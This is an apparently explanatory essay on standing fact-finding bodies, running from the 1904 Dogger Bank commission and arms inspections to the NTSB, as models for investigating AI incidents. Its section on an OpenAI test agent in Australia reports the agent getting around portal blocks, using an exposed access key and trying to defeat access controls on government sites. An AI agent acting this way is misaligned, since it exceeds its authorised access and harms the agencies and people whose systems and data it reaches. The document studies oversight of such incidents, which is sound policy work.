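# Standing fact-finding bodies for AI incidents and compliance

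## What a fact-finding body does

A fact-finding body establishes what happened, or whether someone followed a rule, and reports its findings. It does not make rules, punish anyone or award damages. The parties to a dispute set up an ad hoc body after the dispute has begun and dissolve it once it has reported. A standing body has its members, powers and procedures in place before a dispute begins. Governments have used fact-finding bodies since the end of the nineteenth century, mostly for disputes between states. Researchers now propose similar bodies for artificial intelligence, where the disputed fact may be what a system did or whether its developer kept a safety commitment.

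### The Dogger Bank inquiry

On the night of 21–22 October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to the war with Japan opened fire on British trawlers from Hull near the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes, killed two men, wounded six and sank a boat. The Russian admiral, Rojdestvensky, gave an account that contradicted the fishermen's. Within a week, a newspaper in Portland, Oregon, reported under the headline *Steps for War* (1904) that Britain was readying ships and buying large quantities of coal.

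France suggested an international commission of inquiry, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, and Britain and Russia accepted. They set its terms in the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia*, signed on 25 November 1904. Five naval officers would sit in Paris, one each from Britain, Russia, France and the United States, and a fifth chosen by those four (an Austrian admiral). They would report on all the circumstances, particularly who was responsible and the degree of blame. The commissioners would decide by majority, and the two governments would share the costs.

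The commission reported on 26 February 1905. The American ambassador in London sent home a translation, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), which recounts the night's events in order. A Russian transport, the Kamchatka, had fallen behind with engine trouble. Around eight in the evening it fired on a Swedish ship and some unknown vessels, then sent a wireless message that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. The admiral calculated that torpedo boats could reach him at about one in the morning. Around then his lookouts saw a green rocket, the trawlers' routine signal for changing tack, and then an unlit vessel that they took for a torpedo boat. Another Russian division had met the same trawlers a little earlier, seen by searchlight that they were harmless, and sailed on.

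The majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that Rojdestvensky was responsible, and that he had no justification for opening fire. The Russian commissioner dissented because he was convinced that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. The commissioners could only guess what the gunners had been aiming at. Several shells had hit the Russian cruiser Aurora, so the flagship's lookouts may have mistaken one of their own ships for the enemy. The commissioners said they could not determine why the firing to port had continued.

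They ended by declaring that nothing in their findings discredited the admiral's military qualities or his humanity. This was an odd statement to make after finding that the fire on the fishermen was unjustified, and they probably included it partly so that Russia would accept the report. Russia accepted it and paid Britain about $300,000.

### From the Hague commissions to the Bryan treaties

The procedure Britain and Russia used was only five years old. After the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour in 1898, Spanish and American boards investigated separately and reached different conclusions. At The Hague the next year, governments adopted the *1899 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, which included six articles on joint commissions of inquiry. The articles recommended such commissions for disagreements about facts "involving neither honour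 nor vital interests". For each commission, the parties had to sign a special agreement defining the facts to examine and the investigators' powers. They promised to supply evidence "as fully as they may think possible", so whoever held the evidence decided how much to share. The report would only state facts, and the parties remained completely free to decide how to respond. Britain and Russia stretched these limits the first time they were applied, since a navy's honour was plainly at stake and the two governments asked for a finding on blame.

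The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, the product of a second conference, supplied much of the missing procedure. The president of the commission questions witnesses one at a time. Witnesses may not read from a prepared text, and each checks and signs the record of their own testimony. Commissioners need a state's permission to visit a site on its territory, and they must summon both parties' representatives to the visit. The report remains valid even if a member refuses to sign it. The commission presents the report at a public sitting, but the supporting documents stay confidential unless the commission and the parties agree to publish them. The convention also let commissions use a permanent office at The Hague but gave them no permanent members, so every inquiry still began with a negotiation.

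States seldom bothered. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five reports between 1905 and 1962, all of them about ships.

William Jennings Bryan, the US secretary of state, wanted the commission in place before a dispute arose. Starting with El Salvador in August 1913, he negotiated a series of nearly identical treaties, about twenty by the following summer. The British one, the *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1914), is typical. Each government names one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and the two governments agree on a fifth member from neither country. They have six months from ratification to fill the seats, even if there is no dispute. When diplomacy fails, disputes "of every nature whatsoever" go to the commission unless an existing agreement settles them. The commission has a year to report, and until then neither side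 may go to war. It can offer its services without a request if its members are unanimous. The governments must give it all the facilities its investigation requires, a firmer promise than the Hague wording.

Once the report was in, both sides could act as they liked. *The Commoner*, Bryan's own newspaper, defended this freedom as the condition for covering every kind of question, presumably because no government would have submitted questions of honour to a body whose findings could bind it. *Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties*, a journal note from the First World War, pointed out that the United States had such treaties with Britain, France and Russia but with none of the other warring powers, and expected them to prevent war with those three. The forecast came true, but the United States fought on the Allied side, so the treaties' effect on the peace is hard to judge.

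### What counts as fact-finding

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991) defines fact-finding as "any activity designed to obtain detailed knowledge of the relevant facts" of a dispute or situation that UN organs have to deal with. This definition is broad, and a comparison with related activities shows more clearly what counts as fact-finding.

A regulator writes or applies rules and can usually penalise those who break them. A court or arbitral tribunal makes a binding decision about what the law requires given the facts. Under the Hague conventions, states that go to arbitration undertake to obey the award, but they make no such commitment when they go to an inquiry. An auditor compares an organisation with a standard and can pass it without investigating why something went wrong. A scientific assessment, such as one by the Intergovernmental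 Panel on Climate Change, summarises published research on a general question, whereas fact-finders collect new evidence about a particular one.

An investigator of an AI model starts from a failure that occurred in real use and that tests before release could not anticipate. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that such tests look for failures someone anticipated, under controlled conditions, while real use produces failures the tests could not anticipate. Testing and investigation are easy to confuse because the same experts may do both.

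A finding can bind the parties without turning the investigators into judges. The United Nations' 1992 handbook on the peaceful settlement of disputes cites an inquiry procedure in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which findings of fact are conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise. The handbook also notes that a commission asked to recommend a solution is hard to distinguish from a conciliator. Attribution, a finding about who was responsible, is a similar borderline case. Whether an admiral gave an order is a question of fact, but the degree of blame, which the Dogger Bank commissioners had to assess, is partly a verdict.

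One of Bryan's commissions shows why a body should be classified by its task in the case at hand rather than by what it was set up to do. In 1976 Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean minister, and Ronni Moffitt died in an attack in Washington. As the *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992) recounts, the United States invoked its 1914 treaty with Chile in January 1989 to have the facts investigated. The two governments then settled most of the matter themselves. Chile agreed to pay without admitting liability, and they asked the commission only to set the amount, as though liability were established. It awarded, among other sums, $1.2 million to Letelier's widow and sons for lost financial support. The treaty had set up the commission to find facts, but in this case it acted as a compensation tribunal and never reported on who was behind the killings.

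### Explaining an incident and verifying compliance

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A transcript is the record of what an agent read, wrote and did in one run, and it sometimes includes the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, for instance to write code, so problems can occur that no customer sees.

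An AI incident is an event in which a system's behaviour or use caused harm or crossed a boundary someone had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Legal definitions differ. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred, while California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a model evaded its controls but did no damage, the event could meet the Californian definition but not the European one.

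Suppose an AI agent inside a company copies files it had no permission to access. An outsider might want to know how this happened and whether the company was monitoring its agents as it had promised. Investigating the incident and checking compliance are different jobs, and an institution that is good at one may be bad at the other.

Investigators explaining an incident know that something went wrong and work backwards from it. For an AI incident, they would read transcripts and logs. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as documented safeguards and approvals, because the cause may be a decision that somebody approved. The company may well want to know the cause too, since the same failure could happen there again. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this job for transport accidents.

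Verifying compliance means checking whether a party has kept a rule, and there may be no incident to investigate. An inspection begins on a scheduled date, on suspicion or at another party's demand. Inspectors have to cover a whole period and a whole organisation, often to show that something did not happen, which no single document can prove. Cooperation is also harder to get, because a party that has broken the rule has reason to hide the evidence, and one that has complied may still have unrelated secrets to protect. The International Atomic Energy Agency works under these conditions. It inspects nuclear facilities and reports what it finds, but Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Governing dual-use technologies* that it can take no action itself and leaves sanctions to the UN Security Council.

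Explaining incidents and checking compliance can conflict. An honest explanation of an incident may reveal a broken rule, and a company that expects this will be guarded from the start, even if its engineers want to know the cause. Russia had plenty to lose from an explanation in 1904 and took part anyway, but the alternative was a possible war with Britain. An AI developer will rarely face an alternative that bad.

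### The case for and against a standing body

Britain and Russia took 34 days after the shooting to agree on terms, while British ships made ready. The commission reported 93 days after that. A standing body could have begun work in the first week.

Time matters mostly because evidence gets lost. The Russian squadron sailed on, and the commissioners later found that they lacked the details to explain part of the firing. AI evidence may be lost even more easily. Sidhu and colleagues think that preserving the context of an incident may require continuous, real-time logging, and they doubt that current agents' memory systems record enough for an investigator to trace what happened. Logging users' data also raises privacy problems that someone has to resolve beforehand. If its founders give it the power, a standing body can decide in advance which logs a developer must keep, whereas an ad hoc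 panel can only ask for the logs that exist.

With a standing body, the parties also don't have to negotiate the terms of each inquiry, a process in which the party with the most to hide can narrow the question. Standing bodies also build up skill in running inquiries, which is separate from expertise in the subject. The admirals in Paris knew how a trawler looks by searchlight, but five inquiries in 57 years gave nobody much practice at running one.

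The best argument against standing bodies is that permanent bodies for settling disputes between states have mostly gone unused. According to the United Nations handbook, the General Assembly created a panel for inquiry and conciliation in 1949 that nobody had used by the time the handbook was written. A register of fact-finding experts followed in 1968. It had 189 nominations from 42 states by 1970, but nobody did anything with it after that. The treaty between the United States and Chile had been in force for 73 years before the Letelier case, and the two governments then had to name all five commissioners in a new agreement. A speaker in a United Nations committee guessed that permanent commissions of inquiry had failed in practice because states had bound themselves to use them and the commissions could act on their own initiative. If so, the features that make such a body strong also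 deter its members.

The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Series No. 611* (1914), a treaty between the United States and Uruguay, avoided the cost of idle staff by paying commissioners only while they were investigating. This saves money, but a commission without a working staff is little more than a list of names and delivers few of the benefits that justify having one. The treaty also let either government replace its own commissioner at any time before an investigation began, including just after a dispute broke out, when the temptation to do so is greatest.

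Capture can also happen more slowly. Permanent investigators of frontier AI would deal with the same few companies year after year, depend on them for access and perhaps hope to work for them later. An ad hoc panel disbands before such ties form, though members picked by the parties have ties to them from the start. Mandates also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that classifies incidents by technology and predates the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other".

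The history of idle fact-finding bodies is a warning mainly about those that wait for governments to call on them. It applies less to a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which has work whenever there is a serious crash. Whether AI would keep a permanent staff busy depends on how broadly the body's founders define the incidents it can investigate. A body that could investigate near misses would have far more to do than one that had to wait for deaths.

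## Who may start an inquiry and who may block it

A standing body's trigger is the request, vote or event that entitles it to begin an inquiry. Whether the body gets any work depends on this trigger. Under each of the five main kinds of trigger, somebody can block the inquiry at some point.

| Trigger | Who can block the inquiry | When |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of both sides | Either side | Before it starts, by refusing or by haggling over terms |
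| Request by one side | The other side, if investigators need its permission to enter | At the border or the door |
| Vote | Enough of the voters | Within hours or days of the request |
| An official's decision | The official, or whoever the official answers to | Before it starts, often by doing nothing |
| Automatic threshold | Whoever measures or reports the event | When deciding whether the event counts |

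Real institutions mix these arrangements. A state may be able to start an inquiry alone, but only against states that agreed to this years earlier. A government that cannot stop an investigation from opening can often refuse the investigators entry.

### The Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a fifteen-member body that has existed since 1991, investigates alleged serious violations of the Geneva Conventions, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war. Under Article 90 of the conventions' First Additional Protocol of 1977, a state can declare in advance that it accepts the commission's inquiries. If two states at war have both made this declaration, either can start an inquiry into the other's conduct. Otherwise the commission needs the other side's consent. The commission cannot publish its findings unless all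 the parties ask it to.

More than seventy states have made the declaration, but some of the states that fight most often have not. In October 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The charity called for the commission to investigate, and the commission offered its services to the American and Afghan governments. The United States had never joined the protocol and Afghanistan had not made the declaration, so the commission needed consent from both governments, and neither gave it.

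The commission's first investigation, in 2017, began outside the Article 90 procedure. That April, an explosion under a vehicle used by unarmed monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) killed a paramedic in a part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists. As a non-state body, the OSCE could not request an inquiry under the protocol, so it signed a separate agreement with the commission for a forensic investigation. The agreement left out criminal responsibility, which made it easier for everyone to cooperate. In September, the commission reported that the vehicle had hit an anti-vehicle mine and that the monitors had not been its particular target.

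Russia and Ukraine had both made the declaration by then, so either could have demanded an inquiry into the other's conduct of the war. Neither did, and Russia withdrew its declaration in 2019. A state that accepts inquiries in advance gives up its veto only until it withdraws that acceptance.

### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

Any UN member state can report an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons to the Secretary-General and ask for an investigation. The General Assembly created this procedure in 1987, in resolution 42/37 C. The Secretary-General decides whether to investigate, and the Security Council, where five states hold a veto, has no vote on it. With no permanent inspectorate, the Secretary-General assembles a team for each case, drawing on a roster of experts and laboratories that governments nominate.

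A quick decision to open an inquiry achieves little if the investigators can't get access. On 19 March 2013 the Syrian government reported a chemical attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on rebels. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced an investigation two days later. France and Britain then asked for the team to also investigate other alleged attacks, including ones the opposition blamed on the government. Syria would admit the team only to Khan al-Asal. The inspectors waited in Cyprus while diplomats argued, and did not reach Damascus until 18 August, 150 days after the announcement.

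Three days after the inspectors arrived in Damascus, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the city's Ghouta suburbs. The inspectors were at the first site by 26 August and reported on 16 September that they had clear and convincing evidence of sarin. Syria could still have refused them access, but with the team already in the city and the world watching, a refusal would have looked like an admission of guilt. Their mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who. Later investigators took up that question.

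### Votes to start and votes to stop

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires a vote before an on-site inspection can go ahead. Under Article IV, a member that suspects a secret nuclear test can request an inspection, using data from the treaty's monitoring stations or its own technical intelligence. An Executive Council of 51 members then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 must vote in favor. The suspected state has no veto, but 22 members can block the inspection by abstaining or staying away. The treaty is not in force, because several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

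Within 25 days of the council's approval, the inspectors send a progress report, and a majority of all council members can then end the inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires a vote to stop a challenge inspection rather than to start one. Under Article IX, one member can demand such an inspection at a place in another member's territory, at short notice. The convention's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop it, which takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes. The members must also consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

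Suppose that in each council a third of the members support an inspection, a third oppose it and a third abstain. The nuclear inspection fails because it gets only 17 of the 30 votes it needs. The chemical inspection goes ahead because its opponents have only about 14 of the 31 votes they need to block it. Members who don't want to offend anybody will tend to abstain, so which side must collect the votes probably matters more than the exact size of the majority required.

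Both treaties discourage careless requests. A member that abuses the procedure may have to pay some of the costs, and under the test ban treaty it can also temporarily lose its right to make requests.

Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can block an inspection in practice. The convention gives the inspected state no right to refuse, but the 1998 American law that implements it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Using this power would put the United States in breach of the convention, but it would still keep the inspectors out.

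### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

No member has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The United States has for years published reports that accuse Russia and Iran of violating the convention, but it has not demanded an inspection in either country. If the main reason for the lack of demands were that the threat of inspection deters violations, members would have few such suspicions about each other. Deterrence may still play a part, because states know that inspectors could arrive at any site within days. It may also have helped get members to destroy all the stockpiles they declared, the last of them in 2023.

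Article IX also lets a member try to settle doubts more quietly by putting questions to another member, which has ten days to answer. Consultation may well resolve minor doubts about declarations, but it cannot explain why members hold back from demanding an inspection after it fails. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, an opposition politician, with a nerve agent. Russia replied with questions of its own. The 45 were not satisfied, but none of them demanded an inspection.

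A request for a challenge inspection is also a formal accusation, and the first would seem more hostile because nobody has made one before. This is partly due to how members use the procedure. In 1986 in Stockholm, European and North American governments agreed to accept a few inspections of their military activities each year, without a right to refuse. The United States inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following summer. These inspections became routine, and a request no longer implied that the other side had done something wrong.

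Still, the United States already makes its accusations in public, and an inspection adds the risk of being proved wrong. In 1993, before the convention took effect, the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology. A challenge inspection could easily find nothing too, because inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before entering the site. A guilty state could use that time to move a small quantity of chemicals, then cite the inspectors' report as proof of its innocence.

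Fear of retaliation is harder to test, because a government that holds back for this reason will not say so. The American refusal law at least suggests that the US government worried about inspectors in its own facilities.

Fear of an empty result seems the best of these explanations, because it fits the cases where members had strong suspicions, asked questions, got poor answers and still did nothing more. If so, making challenge inspections easier to start would not produce many more of them. Members would need better evidence about where to look, or a procedure in which finding nothing was an ordinary outcome.

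### The OpenAI agent in Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an unreleased model by giving it research questions to answer from public statistics. The model ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments.

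Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training and testing runs. The team began that review after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.

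OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the event by the American date. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42am. The agency's staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the incident public on 24 September.

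OpenAI said it had spent the weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned to inform people even when it did not yet have all the facts (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

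It is less clear what the agent did. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and the agent had found a way around the blocks. Martin (2026) challenged this account the next day in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*. Archived copies of the website's code showed that the site sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. On this reading, the agent may have gone where the site directed it, and the files it was said to have written may have been charts the portal produced for every user. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check what it had done.

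OpenAI's own statements suggest that the bypass was real. On 10 September, it told Services Australia by email that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a private account or password, and had created a small test file there. Ordinary chart images would not explain that file. On 28 September, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The logs would help settle both the dispute over the bypass and the discrepancy over credentials.

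The government's early account of three other websites also needed correcting. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agents' dealings with them appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key at the Victorian health department, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency.

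### What Australia has found out since

Albanese set up a taskforce for an urgent review and announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate. The investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). In November, Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including mandatory incident reporting and a new regulator. The government had not yet released the full report.

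*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The legal conclusion therefore came without a criminal inquiry into the facts. Any affected agency could have triggered an inquiry by reporting a crime, but apparently none did.

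So far, the public knows that the portal had a vulnerability, that OpenAI admits unauthorised access, and that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence of access to patients' records. OpenAI investigated its own model, and the government investigated an intrusion that its own agency had missed. No investigator independent of both has published an account of what the agent did.

### Which trigger would have worked

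Australia already had a body that might have investigated the intrusion, the Cyber Incident Review Board. The government had appointed it seven weeks earlier, on 1 May 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *The Cyber Incident Review Board*. Section 46 of the Cyber Security Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) lets the minister, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an affected entity or any board member refer an incident to the board. The intrusion would probably have qualified, since the board can review incidents that involve novel methods or seriously concern the public. During a review, the board can require companies involved in the incident to hand over documents.

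But the board must wait until the immediate response has ended. The portal was still offline on 25 September, so a review could hardly have begun before October. The minister must also approve the terms of reference, and so can block a review. In this case, the minister was a member of the government whose agency had missed the intrusion. It is not clear whether anyone referred the case to the board.

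An inquiry by consent might have been possible too. OpenAI had offered evidence in its first email and soon apologised in public, so it would have found it hard to refuse. If the two sides had taken 34 days to agree on terms, as Britain and Russia did in 1904, the inquiry would have opened in late October.

If Australia had been able to start an inquiry alone, it could have done so on 11 September, when its staff read the email, though it might have taken longer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Requiring a vote, as in the test ban model, would have added up to four days. The vote might well have failed, because few members would use their political influence on an incident that Albanese himself called minor. Under the chemical weapons rule, opponents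 would have had to gather a large majority within hours to stop the inquiry.

All of these triggers depend on somebody outside OpenAI knowing about the incident. Only an automatic threshold could have started an independent inquiry before the email. If OpenAI had been required to report to a standing body whenever it recorded an intrusion into someone else's system, an inquiry could have begun around 12 August, four weeks before Services Australia heard anything but eight weeks after the event. An earlier inquiry would have required OpenAI to notice the intrusion sooner, so a reporting duty also needs a monitoring duty.

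Australia had no such reporting duty in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law requiring notification, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Even with an automatic threshold, whoever decides whether an event has crossed it can block an inquiry. OpenAI did not tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare about the activity on the institute's website until 24 September, because it had judged that the activity fell below its disclosure thresholds. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not explained what those thresholds are. A company that must report only "unauthorised access" can also decide that a badly configured website had authorised its agent, and report nothing. Whether the agent was authorised was the fact in dispute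 in the Medicare case. A duty to report any apparent attempt to get around a restriction, successful or not, would have covered both agencies and left the disputed facts to the investigators.

Such a broad duty would produce many reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and the company expected it to take months. A standing body could not investigate every report, so an official on its staff would again decide which inquiries go ahead. It is better for the body to hold this veto than for the company to hold it, provided that the body publishes its reasons for declining a case and an affected party can insist on an inquiry.

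## Accident boards as a model for AI incidents

Proposals for an AI investigator usually take the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as their model. The NTSB has a permanent staff and strong legal powers. It also has far more cases than it can study in depth, so it already has to choose which ones to prioritize, as an AI investigator would if it received a large number of reports.

The NTSB is a fairly small agency. According to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 in fiscal year 2024, and it runs on about $145 million a year. Each year it takes on more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States and helps with about 450 abroad. It must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country. It also investigates rail and pipeline accidents that are serious enough, and it chooses which highway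 crashes to examine.

### How the NTSB investigates

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB went through all its usual steps in the investigation, and some of the evidence was missing.

The first step is notification. Federal regulations require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of some serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire, even if nobody is hurt. The operator may not spend weeks establishing the facts first, whereas OpenAI did so before it told Australia about the Medicare portal.

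The operator must then preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and all related records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, people may disturb the wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage. Some evidence is still lost despite this duty. The Alaska Airlines cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time. A schoolteacher found the door plug in his garden, but investigators never found the four bolts that should have held it in place.

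If a company holds back evidence, the board can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the board can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The same law lets the board publish trade secrets to protect health and safety, even if the company objects, but the board must first notify the people concerned and let them comment, in closed session if they comment orally.

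The investigators rely heavily on the companies they are investigating. Under the party system, the NTSB invites organisations whose products or staff were involved to contribute technical experts. The parties in the Alaska Airlines case included Boeing, the airline, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, and unions representing the crew. NTSB staff lead the experts in groups that collect and check the facts. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers' representatives, and only the NTSB may release information about the investigation. The parties can propose findings but have no part in the board's analysis or vote.

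The NTSB's party system gives a small agency access to engineers who know the aircraft, but it also lets a company that expects lawsuits help establish the facts. The RAND Corporation, which reviewed the system for the board in the late 1990s, warned about this conflict of interest. The main protection is that the parties distrust each other. If a manufacturer blames the pilots, an expert from their union can object. The board can also discipline a party. After Boeing gave reporters non-public information about the door plug investigation in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigation's material.

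The five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause. In June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident, they found that Boeing had failed to provide the training, guidance and oversight its workers needed to follow its process for removing parts. Workers had taken out the bolts during repairs at the factory and nobody had put them back. The board also faulted the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not made Boeing fix repeated problems of this kind.

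The NTSB then made 19 new recommendations to Boeing and the FAA, but it cannot enforce them. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, while companies may ignore theirs. The NTSB has issued 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and credits its reputation for how many of them led to safety features.

Finally, federal law bars anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This gives companies limited protection, because the bar covers the board's conclusions but not the facts its investigators collected. A passenger who sues Boeing can't show a jury the board's finding of probable cause, but can use the investigators' factual reports and hire an expert to draw the same conclusion from them.

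### Blame and candour

Most of the world separates safety inquiries from liability in a similar way. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN's aviation agency adopted in 1951, sets rules for how states investigate accidents. The sole objective is prevention: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." The annex keeps inquiries into blame separate and restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings. The Dogger Bank commissioners, by contrast, had to assess blame.

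The usual argument for the rule is that it encourages witnesses to be candid. A mechanic may know the reason the night shift skips a step, which no recorder will show, and is more likely to explain it if the answer can't be used to prosecute or dismiss anyone.

The best evidence comes from reporting schemes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain, but only their own airline had heard about it. In 1975 the FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which could not punish anyone, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than a million from pilots and controllers. When Denmark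 made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and free of punishment in 2001, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

These schemes mostly collect reports of minor errors, so they are only indirect evidence about witnesses to a disaster. Such witnesses are also promised less protection than people often assume. U.S. law bars the use of the board's report in suits for damages, but it gives nobody immunity from prosecution. Readers of the door plug report will also see that it blames Boeing, even if the report has no legal effect.

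### When prosecutors investigate too

Safety investigations that run alongside criminal inquiries have a mixed record, which suggests that candour does not depend entirely on freedom from punishment. Some of the worst trouble between the two has been over access to the evidence.

After an Air France Concorde crashed outside Paris in July 2000, a judge and the accident bureau in France ran parallel investigations. British investigators, who had a right to take part because Britain had helped to build the aircraft, complained that the judicial authorities restricted their access to the wreckage. The bureau traced the crash to a metal strip that had fallen from a Continental Airlines jet and burst a tyre. A court convicted the airline and one of its mechanics of manslaughter in 2010, and an appeal court overturned both convictions in 2012.

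A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded in April 2013 and killed 15 people. Federal agents treated the site as a possible crime scene. The US Chemical Safety Board complained that they had kept its investigators out for weeks and moved much of the physical evidence. The board's 2016 report explained why the fertiliser exploded but not what had started the fire. The agents later announced that the fire had been set deliberately, but no one has been convicted.

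In the door plug case, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation while the NTSB was still trying to find out who had worked on the door. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, wrote to senators in March 2024 that attention to workers' names might discourage them from talking. She told NTSB staff to protect the workers' identities. The board still determined a probable cause, partly because it had a photograph from a text message between Boeing employees that showed bolts missing.

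A safety inquiry can continue despite a criminal one, especially if it has documents as well as witnesses. It also helps to settle in advance which inquiry has priority. In the United States, the NTSB's does, unless the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that the accident may have been a deliberate crime.

For AI incidents, the dispute over access should be easier to avoid, because two teams can work from identical copies of a log. Candid testimony may be harder to get. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026. The bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards. An accident investigator would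 want to ask about the same facts, including who had seen earlier warnings and what they did about them. If the bill passed without protection for testimony, lawyers would probably tell engineers not to answer. Investigators could still learn from the logs what the agent did, but the logs would be much less useful for explaining why the company let it run.

### Two weaker boards

Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 and modeled it on the NTSB. The board began work in 1998. It investigates chemical accidents, can issue subpoenas, and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. Its formal powers are close to the NTSB's, but its budget is about a tenth as large.

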